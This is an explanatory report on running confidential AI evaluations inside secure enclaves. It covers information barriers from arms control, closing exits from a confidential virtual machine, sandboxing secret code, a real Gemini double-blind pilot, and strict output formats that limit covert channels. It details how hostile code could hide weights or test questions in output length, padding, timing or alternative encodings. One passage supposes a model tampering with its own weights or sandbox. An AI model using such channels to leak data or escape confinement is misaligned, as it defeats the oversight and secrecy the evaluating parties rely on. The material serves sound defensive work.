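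In June 2026, Gloria Z judged that hardware was still very far from being as easy to audit as reproducible open-source software, though further along than many people realise. She describes progress by projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security components. Some of these designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But the designs cover a small part of a server, and an open design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

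She also sees a commercial reason for vendors to become more open. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for AI services that are supposed to keep users' data hidden from the companies, and customers can verify such claims only if outsiders can audit the system. It is hard to predict whether this will persuade chipmakers to open their microcode.

### The same problem with nuclear warheads

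Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. When a state agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, inspectors want to confirm that the object is a real warhead, but its radiation would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is an instrument that measures the radiation, compares the result with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light.

In a warhead inspection, both sides have to trust the measuring instrument. The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that the instrument won't leak the measurements, and checking this is called certification. The inspector needs to know that the instrument's light reflects what it measured, and that the host hasn't built in a hidden switch that turns the light green. That check is called authentication. In a confidential evaluation, each party has to do both checks, since each has a secret to protect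 and a result to rely on.

The two checks interfere with each other. After the host certifies the instrument, the inspector wants to take it away and examine it, but could then add a transmitter. If the host gets it back for another check, the host could add a switch. Whoever last had the instrument in private is therefore under suspicion. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* sums up the problem as "Who gets it last?" (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012).

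One solution is to build several identical copies of the inspection instrument. Both sides design it together, and the host certifies every copy. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and another to keep, which the inspector can take home and dismantle completely. The inspector is never left alone with the copy used for the inspection.

This leaves some risk. Suppose there are ten copies and a thorough examination always detects tampering. If the host alters five of them, there is a 28 per cent chance that the inspector will use an altered copy and take home a clean one. If the inspector takes home four copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to 11 per cent. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive, partly because both sides have to guard all the copies.

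People can also disrupt a sound procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a joint US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 that led to friction because the two sides had different expectations. For example, the inspecting team had not expected to have to justify particular authentication tasks.

### What Norway and the United Kingdom built

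Norway and the United Kingdom began developing an information barrier in 2007, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that two prototypes had their first field test in June 2009. Early versions detected radioactive cobalt, a stand-in for the material in a weapon.

A later version, described in Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), determines whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold without showing the ratio. The team tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples.

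The team wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is an ordinary programming language that needs a compiler. Assembly code is close to machine code and needs only a simpler translator, so it leaves less room for an attack like Thompson's, but it is harder to read. The 2015 working paper does not conclude which version is easier to authenticate.

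The instrument worked in the laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom stress that it is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They recommend that both parties agree on the full specification, including the data, analysis, hardware and software. They also distinguish trust from confidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would detect cheating. A confidential evaluation should give both parties that confidence.

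### A processor from the 1970s

By 2019, after some thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both hosts and inspectors. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blame a lack of trust in the electronics. They based their own barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, while current processors have billions.

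Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for using such an old chip. It is so limited that hiding a back door in its software would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that anybody in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit.

The instrument records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the counts with a template from an object that both sides accept as genuine, using a standard statistical test:

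χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in group i, and Tᵢ is the template's count. A large χ² means the object differs from the template. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to make the false one. They measured each 150 times, and the test clearly separated the two. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes.

The experiment shows that a very simple computer can do the job, but it does not show that the trust problem is solved. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chip in the instrument was a genuine 6502, perhaps with x-ray images. The prototype also used a separate converter chip and a ready-made power module. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that old computers reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because someone still has to authenticate their software. The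 paper demonstrates an analogue instrument instead.

### Copying the program but not the chip

With software, it largely doesn't matter who has the filter last. Both parties can keep a copy, take it apart in private and rebuild it as often as they like. Neither needs to guard the copy that will run, because the attestation identifies what the enclave loaded. Two files with the same hash are the same file, so examining one copy is enough. An inspector of physical instruments has to choose at random because examining one can't establish with certainty what another is like.

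The same question arises for the processor, since somebody has to own it and keep it somewhere. The parties could buy twenty processors, pick one at random to use and send others to a laboratory. That might catch a host who had tampered with a few of them, but nobody can yet inspect a modern chip completely. Random selection also helps only when the copies differ, and a flaw in the manufacturer's design would be in all twenty.

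Old hardware could help with part of the system. A filter that checks six grades needs far less computing power than Kütt and Glaser's analysis, so the parties could run it on a simple separate chip that receives the enclave's output. The model would still need modern processors, whose makers know that customers will use them to protect AI secrets.

A newer design from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is closer to the arrangement in an enclave. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware for the part of the instrument that handles secret measurements, and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Similarly, an evaluator's grading code may run on a machine that the developer controls.

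An enclave adds a third participant, the chip's manufacturer, which usually belongs to neither side. Two companies may find that reassuring, since the manufacturer gains little from helping one customer cheat another. Between states it is a weakness, because the manufacturer's home government may be able to put pressure on it. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors from one country.

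## Making the filter the only way out

Two parties who have read the filter's source code and rebuilt its image know what the filter will do with any message it receives. They also need to know that nothing can leave the enclave without passing through the filter, which security engineers call complete mediation. In a confidential evaluation, this must include bytes that nobody meant to send, such as an error message that quotes a test question.

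Reading the filter's code cannot show that the filter is the only way out, because the other exits are in other software and in the hardware. Das (2026) points out in *Beyond Attestation* that controlling one interface is not enough if the same information can leave through another. Das lists memory that the host can read, transfers between devices, debuggers, telemetry, storage and network services. The document is one inventor's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, but the list is a useful starting point. Das also supplies a program that decides whether to allow each release, but it does not close the hardware paths around that decision. Closing them is probably harder.

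### The exits from a confidential virtual machine

A virtual machine with a GPU has at least seven kinds of exit that could bypass the filter.

| Exit | How data could leave | How the parties can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The grading code opens a connection and sends the weights | Give secret code no network access |
| Logs | A program prints a test question to a console that the host records | Remove the console and discard whatever secret code prints |
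| Crash dumps | The operating system saves a failed program's memory to disk | Turn dumps off and shut down after a crash |
| Disk | A program writes a file that the host later copies | Make the image read-only and keep temporary files in protected memory |
| Remote login | An administrator logs in and copies files | Leave login software out of the image |
| Host calls | A program puts data in a request to the host, or in memory that the two share | Let only the kernel make such requests |
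| GPU transfers | Data crosses a connection that the host controls | Use the GPU's confidential mode, which encrypts transfers, and check the GPU's own attestation |

These settings help only if the attestation covers them, so they belong in the measured image or the measured policy.

It is easiest to check that an exit is closed when the image leaves out the software that exit needs. If the image contains no login program, for example, there is no need to check whether an administrator configured one correctly. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system with the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login all disabled. Google follows a similar approach in Private AI Compute, a cloud service that answers people's queries with Gemini models. By Google's own account, reported in The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), it has cut off administrative access to the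 programs that handle the queries, nobody can open a command line on the machines with its AI chips, and a hardware unit limits which parts of memory each attached device can reach.

Other exits have to stay partly open, because the weights and tests usually arrive over a network and a virtual machine cannot run without making some requests to its host. The parties have to restrict which programs can use these exits. An ordinary program can reach the host or the GPU only through the kernel, which can block the request. The kernel and the GPU driver are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and secret code must never run with their privileges.

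Encryption alone doesn't stop data from leaking, because whoever holds the key can still read it. If the grading code could encrypt the weights with the evaluator's key and send them over a permitted connection, the host would see only ciphertext, but the evaluator would have the model.

For the six-grade record, the simplest arrangement is to give the grading code a single connection, to the filter, and to give the filter the machine's only outgoing connection. Before sending real secrets, the parties could load dummy weights and deliberately hostile grading code to see whether anything gets out. A leak would reveal an open exit, but a clean result would not prove that none remained.

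### A sandbox around the secret code

The arrangement has to work even though one side is not allowed to read the code that the other side supplies. One solution is to keep the code secret and confine it in a sandbox whose output can leave only through the filter.

Ryoan, a research system from 2016, confines secret code in this way inside SGX enclaves. SGX protects an enclave from everything outside it but does not separate pieces of code inside the same enclave, so Ryoan must do so in software. It adapts Native Client, which Google developed to run machine code safely in a web browser. Native Client restricts a program's instructions so that they can write and jump only within the program's own region of memory.

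Ryoan also controls the size of the output, because length can carry a message even when the contents are encrypted. If a program may return anything from 1 to 2,048 bytes, the length alone can leak 11 bits to an observer. Ryoan makes output length depend only on input length, so the secret data cannot affect it.

Fixed-size outputs are enough when only the owner of the data can decrypt the result. In an evaluation, the result goes to a rival, who reads its contents as well as its length. A fixed 1,000-byte output can carry 8,000 bits of somebody else's secret, so the parties need a filter that restricts the contents too.

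Ryoan's main drawbacks are its slowdown and the amount of code that users have to trust. In *Confidential Attestation*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) put its overhead at 100 per cent on genetic data and measured the core Native Client library at about 19 megabytes of machine code. The slowdown figure is at best a rough guide, because they were presenting a competing system and Ryoan's developers had tested Ryoan on a software emulator.

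A sandbox should add less overhead in an enclave that covers a whole virtual machine, because the processor already separates ordinary programs from the kernel. A flaw in the kernel could still let the secret code escape the sandbox, but the kernel can be public, so both parties can at least read and rebuild it.

### A public checker for secret code

Liu and colleagues' own system, CAT-SGX, instead uses a small public program inside the enclave to inspect the secret code. The program runs the code only if it contains certain safety checks. Both parties can read the program and verify its attestation, but neither has to show its own code to the other.

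The design adapts an older idea called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe and the recipient only has to check the proof. Formal proofs can be a thousand times larger than the program, according to Liu and colleagues, so CAT-SGX uses something simpler:

1. The owner of the secret code compiles it with a special compiler. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the compiler inserts a check that the destination is inside the enclave. It also lists every address that the program may jump to indirectly.
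2. The owner sends the compiled code to the enclave in encrypted form.
3. The public checker follows every path through the code. It rejects the program if a check is missing or if a jump could land just past one.
4. A loader fills in the enclave's real memory boundaries and starts the program.
5. If the program tries to write outside those boundaries, the inserted check stops it.

The parties don't have to trust the compiler, because the checker examines the compiler's output. A corrupted compiler like the one Thompson built could still make the program misbehave in other ways, but it could not remove these checks undetected.

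The program can then communicate only through public routines, which encrypt each message and pad it to a fixed length. These routines can also limit how much the program sends. In one of the paper's examples, a pharmaceutical company's secret program searches a hospital's records for patients who might suit a drug trial. The hospital can allow a single message, either one bit to indicate whether any patients are suitable or one byte to give their number. A developer who has to let an evaluator's secret grading code run next to its weights is in a very similar position to the hospital. The six-grade record would need a ten-bit message.

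The trusted software is fewer than 2,000 lines of code, plus some libraries. It compiles to 1.9 megabytes, a tenth the size of the Native Client library. The paper's abstract reports an overhead of no more than 23 per cent, but its detailed results include higher figures. Across ten standard benchmarks, the checks on memory and jumps added between 0.3 and 25 per cent to the running time. With an extra defence against some side channels, the slowest benchmark took 40 per cent longer.

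CAT-SGX would be difficult to use for a modern AI evaluation. Its checker reads CPU instructions and cannot inspect code that runs on a GPU. The prototype also reserves only 64 megabytes for the secret program, on hardware with about 96 megabytes of usable protected memory, while the compressed Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues audited takes up about four gigabytes.

The guarantee also has gaps. Liu and colleagues argue that their rules stop every explicit leak, citing earlier proofs about similar rules. They assume that people can inspect the checker and confirm it is correct. Programs that do several things at once need further protection, because one part could change a value after another has checked it. The checker also does not establish that the secret program computes the right answer.

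### Redacted code and approved calls

Trask and colleagues rely on a third method, which lets each side read most of the other's code. The code's owner redacts the sensitive parts, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list.

Even secret software consists of ordinary operations. A developer may want to hide how its model combines thousands of additions and multiplications, but it doesn't need to hide the operations themselves. If the hidden parts can call only functions that do local arithmetic, and none that use the network, they have no direct way to send the evaluator's questions anywhere. The same restriction would apply to an evaluator's hidden grading code.

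The method adds little work while the program runs, but it can require a lot of work beforehand. The developer has to write its software entirely with functions from public libraries, whereas large AI companies often write their own functions for speed. Somebody also has to examine each function on the list, because a function may do more than its name indicates.

*Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example from PyTorch, a popular open-source library for building AI models. One PyTorch function packs a list of objects with pickle and sends it to other machines. Pickle is a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, so an attacker can use a malicious pickle file to run any code. Trail of Bits found the same problem in several other functions. A sensible list of allowed functions for an enclave would exclude all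 of them because they use the network. But the use of pickle is easy to miss, and a function that seems to do only local work could have a similar problem.

Python makes this kind of checking harder because a program can assemble a function's name while running. Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict deals with that. The list also controls only which operations the hidden code performs, so the code could still use ordinary arithmetic to copy bits of the weights into the grades.

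Ryoan and CAT-SGX require the owner of the secret code to use a special compiler, and syft-restrict may require the owner to rewrite its software. A sandbox that the virtual machine's kernel enforces requires neither. It also suits GPUs better, because the parties don't need to know what the code on the GPU computes as long as its results can leave only through the filter.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

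OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has twice tested the practical side of double-blind evaluation. Both tests used PySyft, its system for running code on data that the code's author cannot see.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

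A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using fake versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code that would run, along with policies on its inputs, outputs and execution. The results went only to the researcher who started the evaluation, and the enclave then shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

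The trial put no technical limit on what the submitted code could do. Researchers could use any Python code, including third-party packages, so the protection came from the reviewers. They could also see the model's whole design, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

Review alone is weak containment. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a vulnerability in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier. The server did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and it ran approved code in its own process without proper isolation. A reviewer who overlooked one malicious line could have given its author control of the server. The later pilot with Google used version 0.10, which the advisory does not cover.

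### The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google DeepMind and its partners announced the second test on 27 August 2026. This time both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family. The evaluator was AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The test prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark.

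MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately evaluated the same model with its own private prompts, which were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX and one H100 GPU. Google's software for running the model exchanged messages with other programs through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under five per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements of the H100, not from the pilot.

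They describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model or the tests to develop against.
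5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reads the other's redacted code, together with confirmation from syft-restrict that the hidden parts call only approved functions. It then approves the code or refuses.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted it.

The secrets enter the enclave before the parties approve the code that will use them. Between steps 5 and 7, the parties therefore depend on PySyft to block any code that either side has not approved.

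### What AVERI received

Trask and colleagues give two different accounts of what left the enclave. Their overview diagram shows the evaluator receiving "aggregate metrics", meaning totals or averages. In their description of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and AVERI staff judged them. The diagram probably shows the general design rather than the pilot, in which people read individual replies.

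MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) supports this reading. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the outputs from its run, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score for the model.

Full replies can hold far more data than the six-grade record. If AVERI had received 1,000 replies of 2,000 characters each, at eight bits per character, they could have held 16 million bits, enough for about 50,000 lines of Google's source code. Ordinary replies would not reveal such code, since any paying customer can get similar ones. But Google relied on its own review of the evaluation code to prevent that code from hiding other data in the replies.

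Trask and colleagues do not describe a separately verified output filter. The parties controlled which code ran and who received the result, but no independent program checked the result against an agreed format before releasing it.

The paper also acknowledges three limits, all of which increased AVERI's dependence on Google:

- Google could not run the model using only functions from public libraries, because rewriting its software would have taken too much engineering. Some of the code therefore escaped both inspection and the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
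- Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google publishes reference values and the source code, and somebody outside the project validates the build process.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google thus owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that confirmed what the enclave was running. It also supplied code that handled the prompts and that AVERI could not read. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. "Cannot" is too strong for this arrangement, although there is no evidence that Google saw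 the prompts or responses.

The pilot is still a considerable advance on the 2024 trial. A company let a commercial model run beside an outsider's confidential test, and the outsider was willing to load that test onto the company's cloud. Getting each side to agree had previously been an obstacle. The pilot also provides a realistic record of which protections are hard to implement.

### Why a small filter is easier to justify

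The pilot shows how hard it is to establish trust in a whole workload. Google DeepMind, OpenMined and AVERI all wanted the method to work, but they could not bring all of the model's code under inspection or the approved list. Less friendly parties would probably do worse. Each new model could also include new code, which would require the parties to repeat the review.

A filter for the six-grade record is small compared with the whole workload, because it only has to check six values and write them out. Both sides can read it in an afternoon and reuse it for the next model. To trust it, they only have to show that its output is always one of 729 permitted records, which is easier than showing that no part of the workload ever sends out a secret, whatever data it receives.

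A filter would have helped AVERI even though it wanted full replies. Google's unread code could have run in a sandbox, with a filter that encrypted each reply with AVERI's key and padded it to a fixed length. Without padding, code that had seen the prompts could have passed information to Google by varying the length of its replies, because Google operated the cloud and could see the size of the encrypted messages. Trask and colleagues do not mention padding. Even with padding, the code could still have passed information through the timing of its replies.

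The same arrangement protects against the model itself. The launch measurement would stay the same even if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox while running, although Trask and colleagues suggest that the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. The sandbox therefore has to stop the model at runtime, and the filter has to treat all the model's output as potentially hostile.

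This approach has two drawbacks. The parties have to trust the software that confines the secret code, which is far larger than the filter if it includes a general-purpose kernel. They also lose information. AVERI's staff could read a reply and notice something nobody had anticipated, but if the filter releases only six grades, software inside the enclave has to do all the judging. For tests that need human judgement, the parties may have to accept a larger output and rely more on reviewing the evaluator's code.

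## Fixed output formats and verified parsers

Once the filter is the only way out of the enclave, the protection depends on how it checks the grading code's message. The filter could search the message for forbidden content and let the rest through, or it could accept only messages in one exact format. Only an exact format lets the parties calculate the maximum amount of information that can leave.

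### Why searching for secrets fails

A filter that searches for secrets needs a description of what they look like. The evaluator could give it a list of test questions and have it block any output that quotes one. Hostile code could get past this filter by reversing the letters, translating the question into Finnish or writing each letter as a number. Weights are even harder to spot because they are already just numbers. The filter fails if its author overlooks even one disguise that an attacker thinks of.

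A filter with an exact format doesn't have to recognise secrets. For the six-grade record, it works in four steps:

1. It copies the message into its own memory and stops unless the message is exactly six bytes long.
2. It parses the message, which means converting the bytes into typed values. Each byte has to become a pass, a fail or an inconclusive. If one doesn't, the filter stops.
3. It discards the original message.
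4. It serialises the six values, which means turning them back into bytes, and releases the new message.

A typed value is one that the programming language restricts to a declared set. A variable of type "grade" can hold any of the three grades but not a sentence.

The fourth step makes the limit on the output depend on much less code, even though the new message should be identical to the old one. The serialiser receives only six grades, so it can write only 729 different messages, even if a bug in the parser lets through a misspelt grade or some extra bytes. If the filter forwarded the original message, every bug of that kind would be a leak. The first step copies the message so that hostile code sharing memory with the filter can't change it after the check.

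Rewriting doesn't help if the parser's bug corrupts or exposes memory. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL failed to check the length stated in an incoming message, so its reply could include whatever lay next in the server's memory. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the flaw affected up to 55 per cent of the top websites. A release filter with the same flaw could send out pieces of the model.

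### The grammar of the six-grade record

A grammar is an exact description of which strings of bytes are valid. In ABNF, the notation that many internet standards use, the six-grade record takes two lines:

```
record = 6grade
grade  = %x50 / %x46 / %x49
```

The three codes are the bytes for the letters P (pass), F (fail) and I (inconclusive). For example, the message PPFPPI means the model failed the third category, had an inconclusive result in the sixth and passed the others. The record contains no category names, date or comments. The parties already know the names and their order from the policy, whose hash is in the attestation.

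The grammar uses byte codes because a quoted letter in ABNF matches both upper and lower case. If the parties wrote "P" instead, a filter that followed the grammar and forwarded the original bytes would accept 6⁶ = 46,656 messages. Hostile code could then use the choice of case to send six more bits.

### How loose formats add room

A format's capacity grows if it allows more values or several spellings of the same value. If there are N values, each with k spellings, and the filter forwards the original bytes, a record can carry log₂ N + log₂ k bits.

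| Format | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Six letters in a fixed order | 3⁶ = 729 | 9.5 bits |
| The same, in upper or lower case | 6⁶ = 46,656 | 15.5 bits |
| Six named grades in any order | 729 × 720 = 524,880 | 19 bits |
| JSON with an optional space in each gap | 729 × 2²⁶ | 35.5 bits |
| Six scores to the nearest per cent | 101⁶ | about 40 bits |
| Six 64-bit floating-point numbers | up to 2³⁸⁴ | up to 384 bits |

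It is easy to overlook that the order of the fields can carry data. Six fields can appear in 720 orders, enough to encode about 9.5 bits (log₂ 720), so a filter that accepts them in any order doubles the record's capacity without giving an honest reader any more information.

An evaluator would prefer percentages to grades, but percentages would let hostile code send a 128-bit key in four records instead of fourteen. Floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store decimals, would be much worse, since one record could hold three such keys. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it needs only about nine bits of a 64-bit field, and the other 55 could carry a hidden message. The parties could compromise on ten bands per category, which would bring the record to about 20 bits.

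Extra spellings are common in JSON, a text format that web software uses to exchange data. JSON allows spaces around every item. An object with six named grades has 26 places for them, so one optional space in each place adds 26 bits. JSON also allows tabs and two kinds of line break. Allowing each place to be empty or hold one of these four characters would raise the total to about 60 bits. JSON sets no limit on how many can appear in a row, so the capacity is unlimited unless the parties cap the message's length.

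Duplicate fields also leave room for extra information. If a message gives the cyberattack grade twice and the recipient's software uses the second one, the first can contain anything. JSON also allows the same number to be written as 1, 1.0, 1e0 or 10e-1. Choosing among these four spellings in each of six fields adds 12 bits.

Padding can also carry data. Two bits are enough for one grade, so six grades take 12 bits. Computers normally send whole bytes, which leaves four bits over, and the filter has to check that they are zero. Some formats leave much more room. The type of message exploited in the Heartbleed attack must contain at least 16 bytes of random padding, enough to hold a 128-bit key, and the standard tells the recipient to ignore that padding.

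Rewriting the record prevents data from being hidden in the choice between different encodings of the same value, because the serialiser always writes a given value the same way. The values themselves can still carry hidden data. Six 64-bit floating-point scores could hold nearly 384 bits of it, even after the filter had rewritten them perfectly.

### Canonical encoding and non-malleability

An encoding is canonical if each value has exactly one valid byte string. The EverParse paper defines the properties this requires. Let V be the set of valid values, here the 729 sequences of six grades. A parser p takes a byte string and returns a value in V, or ⊥ if it rejects the string. A serialiser s takes a value in V and returns a byte string.

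- The parser is correct with respect to the serialiser if p(s(v)) = v for every v in V. Nothing changes when a value makes the trip to bytes and back.
- The parser is non-malleable if p(x) = p(y) implies that x = y or p(x) = ⊥. No two accepted byte strings mean the same thing.

Correctness and non-malleability together imply that parsing an accepted byte string and then serializing the result returns the original string. Suppose the parser accepts a byte string b and returns v. Correctness gives p(s(v)) = v, so b and s(v) both parse to v. By non-malleability, they are the same string, so s(p(b)) = b.

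Both properties are easy to check for the six-grade record. A person could list all 729 values and confirm that each one is unchanged by the round trip. The parser treats each position separately, so checking non-malleability only requires confirming that it accepts three of the 256 possible bytes and maps them to three different grades. Verified tools are more useful for showing that the actual program behaves like this definition and never reads outside its buffer. They also help with formats too large to check by hand.

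Non-malleability still matters after the filter has rewritten the record, because other people will hash the record or check a signature on it. Bitcoin, for example, identified each transaction by its hash but allowed several valid encodings of the same transaction. An attacker could change the bytes, and therefore the hash, without changing the payment, and the sender might conclude that the payment had failed. According to Ramananandro and colleagues, a proposal to fix the format listed nine sources of malleability. In February 2014, the network confirmed some 30,000 transactions, which moved 300,000 bitcoins, under hashes that differed from the ones submitted. The Mt. Gox exchange blamed such attacks for losing over 850,000 bitcoins, a claim that others heavily dispute.

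### Ordinary JSON, canonical JSON and deterministic CBOR

Parties who want named fields or more complicated records could use an existing canonical format. Canonical JSON is ordinary JSON with extra rules, and RFC 8785 (2020) defines one version. CBOR, an IETF internet standard that encodes the same kind of data in binary, also has a stricter deterministic form.

| | Ordinary JSON | Canonical JSON | Deterministic CBOR |
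|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces between items | Any number | None | The format has none |
| Order of fields | Any | Sorted by name | Sorted by the bytes of each name |
| Duplicate fields | Software may use different copies | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Whole numbers | Several spellings | One prescribed spelling | Shortest form only |

A binary format isn't necessarily canonical. Ordinary CBOR can store the number 5 in one, two, three, five or nine bytes. In a record of six small numbers, the choice of lengths alone could carry nearly 14 extra bits. CBOR also lets a sender start a list without stating its length and mark the end later, which its deterministic form forbids.

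*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner et al., 2025) gives the first machine-checked proof that deterministic CBOR is non-malleable. The proof doesn't cover floating-point numbers, which an evaluation should avoid anyway. The paper also mentions that QCBOR, a commercial-grade library, did not support sorting the fields until February 2025, and that this version was still an early test release in April. So even experienced programmers can find the canonical form hard to implement.

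In deterministic CBOR, the six-grade record could be a list of six numbers from 0 to 2. It would take seven bytes, and the first would always be the same because it only marks the start of a six-item list. The plain six-letter format is probably better for a record this simple, because it is just as strict and people can read it without software.

### How verified parser tools work

EverParse generates parsers from a short description of a format. One component, QuackyDucky, translates the description into F\*, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The translation assembles the parser from combinators, which are functions that build large parsers out of small ones. EverParse already includes a proof of each combinator's properties, so the computer only has to check that each new format combines them correctly.

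A parser for the six-grade record would be built from one that reads a single byte. One combinator would restrict the byte to one of three letters, another would turn each letter into a grade, and a third would apply the resulting parser six times. Each combinator has a condition that keeps the parser non-malleable. For example, turning letters into grades is safe only if different letters give different grades. A parser that read any byte and always returned zero would fail this condition, because all 256 possible bytes would give the same value.

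Users don't have to trust QuackyDucky, because it also writes a formal specification of the format and F\* checks the generated code against it. Someone still has to read that specification and confirm that it describes the intended format. Users also have to trust F\*, as well as the tool that translates the verified code into C and the C compiler.

Verifying parsers this way takes moderate effort. The combinator library is 32,210 lines of F\*, but every format shares it. Bitcoin's format needed a 31-line description, which F\* verified in just under two minutes. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, needed 1,601 lines and 46 minutes. Fitting the new TLS parsers into an existing verified program took more work, with changes to over 200 data types.

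Speed is not an obstacle to using verified parsers. EverParse's code checked Bitcoin blocks about 30 times as fast as the standard Bitcoin software read them, although the comparison favors EverParse because the standard software was also building data structures in memory. The abstract of a later talk, also called *EverParse*, reports that every network packet passing through Microsoft's Azure cloud is parsed first by code from the tool.

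#### What strict checking finds in practice

Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2022), in *ASN1★*, extended EverParse to DER, the format of the certificates that identify websites. DER is supposed to give each value a single encoding, and they gave the first machine-checked proof that it does. They also ran their parser on 10,138 real certificates from a 2010 scan of the internet. It rejected 1,007, and they checked each of these by hand and found that all of them broke the rules.

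Most of the violations were alternative encodings of the same value. In 710 certificates, an optional field contained its default value, which DER requires the writer to leave out. A parser that accepts both forms lets hostile code send one bit per such field by choosing between them. Other certificates wrote the time zone in a forbidden format, and one stored a large number in more bytes than it needed. A standard that prescribes one encoding is therefore not enough if parsers accept others.

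The parser was an unoptimised research tool, and it took 198 seconds to process the certificates. It also failed to finish on 18 of 4,109 lists of revoked certificates, mainly because some are very long.

#### Descriptions that are ambiguous

Ramananandro and colleagues built one tool that handles CBOR in general and another, EverCDDL, that generates a parser for a particular kind of record. EverCDDL first checks that the record's description is unambiguous. It rejects a field that may contain "a whole number or anything", because 42 fits both alternatives. When they applied EverCDDL to a standard for signed messages, they found two places where the standard's formal description disagreed with its text, and corrected the description.

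The general tool has 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of code and proofs, which a computer using 24 cores checked in ten minutes. EverCDDL is about the same size and took half an hour to check. The generated code read a record of eight numbers in 3.3 microseconds, faster than one unverified library and slower than another, but took two to two and a half times as long as those libraries to write one. The difference would not matter in an evaluation that releases a single record.

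Vest is a similar tool for the programming language Rust. It works with Verus, a dialect of Rust that supports proofs, and relies on Rust's rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. Vest cannot handle recursive formats, in which lists may contain other lists to any depth (as Ramananandro and colleagues point out), but the six-grade record doesn't need them.

#### Fields for future versions

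Many formats leave space for fields that later versions may add, and older software skips any it doesn't recognise. In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) verified parsers for one such format, which mobile phone networks use. The format packs data so tightly that a number from 1 to 8 takes three bits. They proved full non-malleability for messages without unknown fields, but could prove only a weaker property for messages that contain them, because a parser that skips a field cannot reproduce it.

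A release record should therefore have no space for future fields. An unknown field is a good place to hide a message, since the format permits it and legitimate software ignores it. If the parties want a seventh category, they should agree on a new record format and a new filter.

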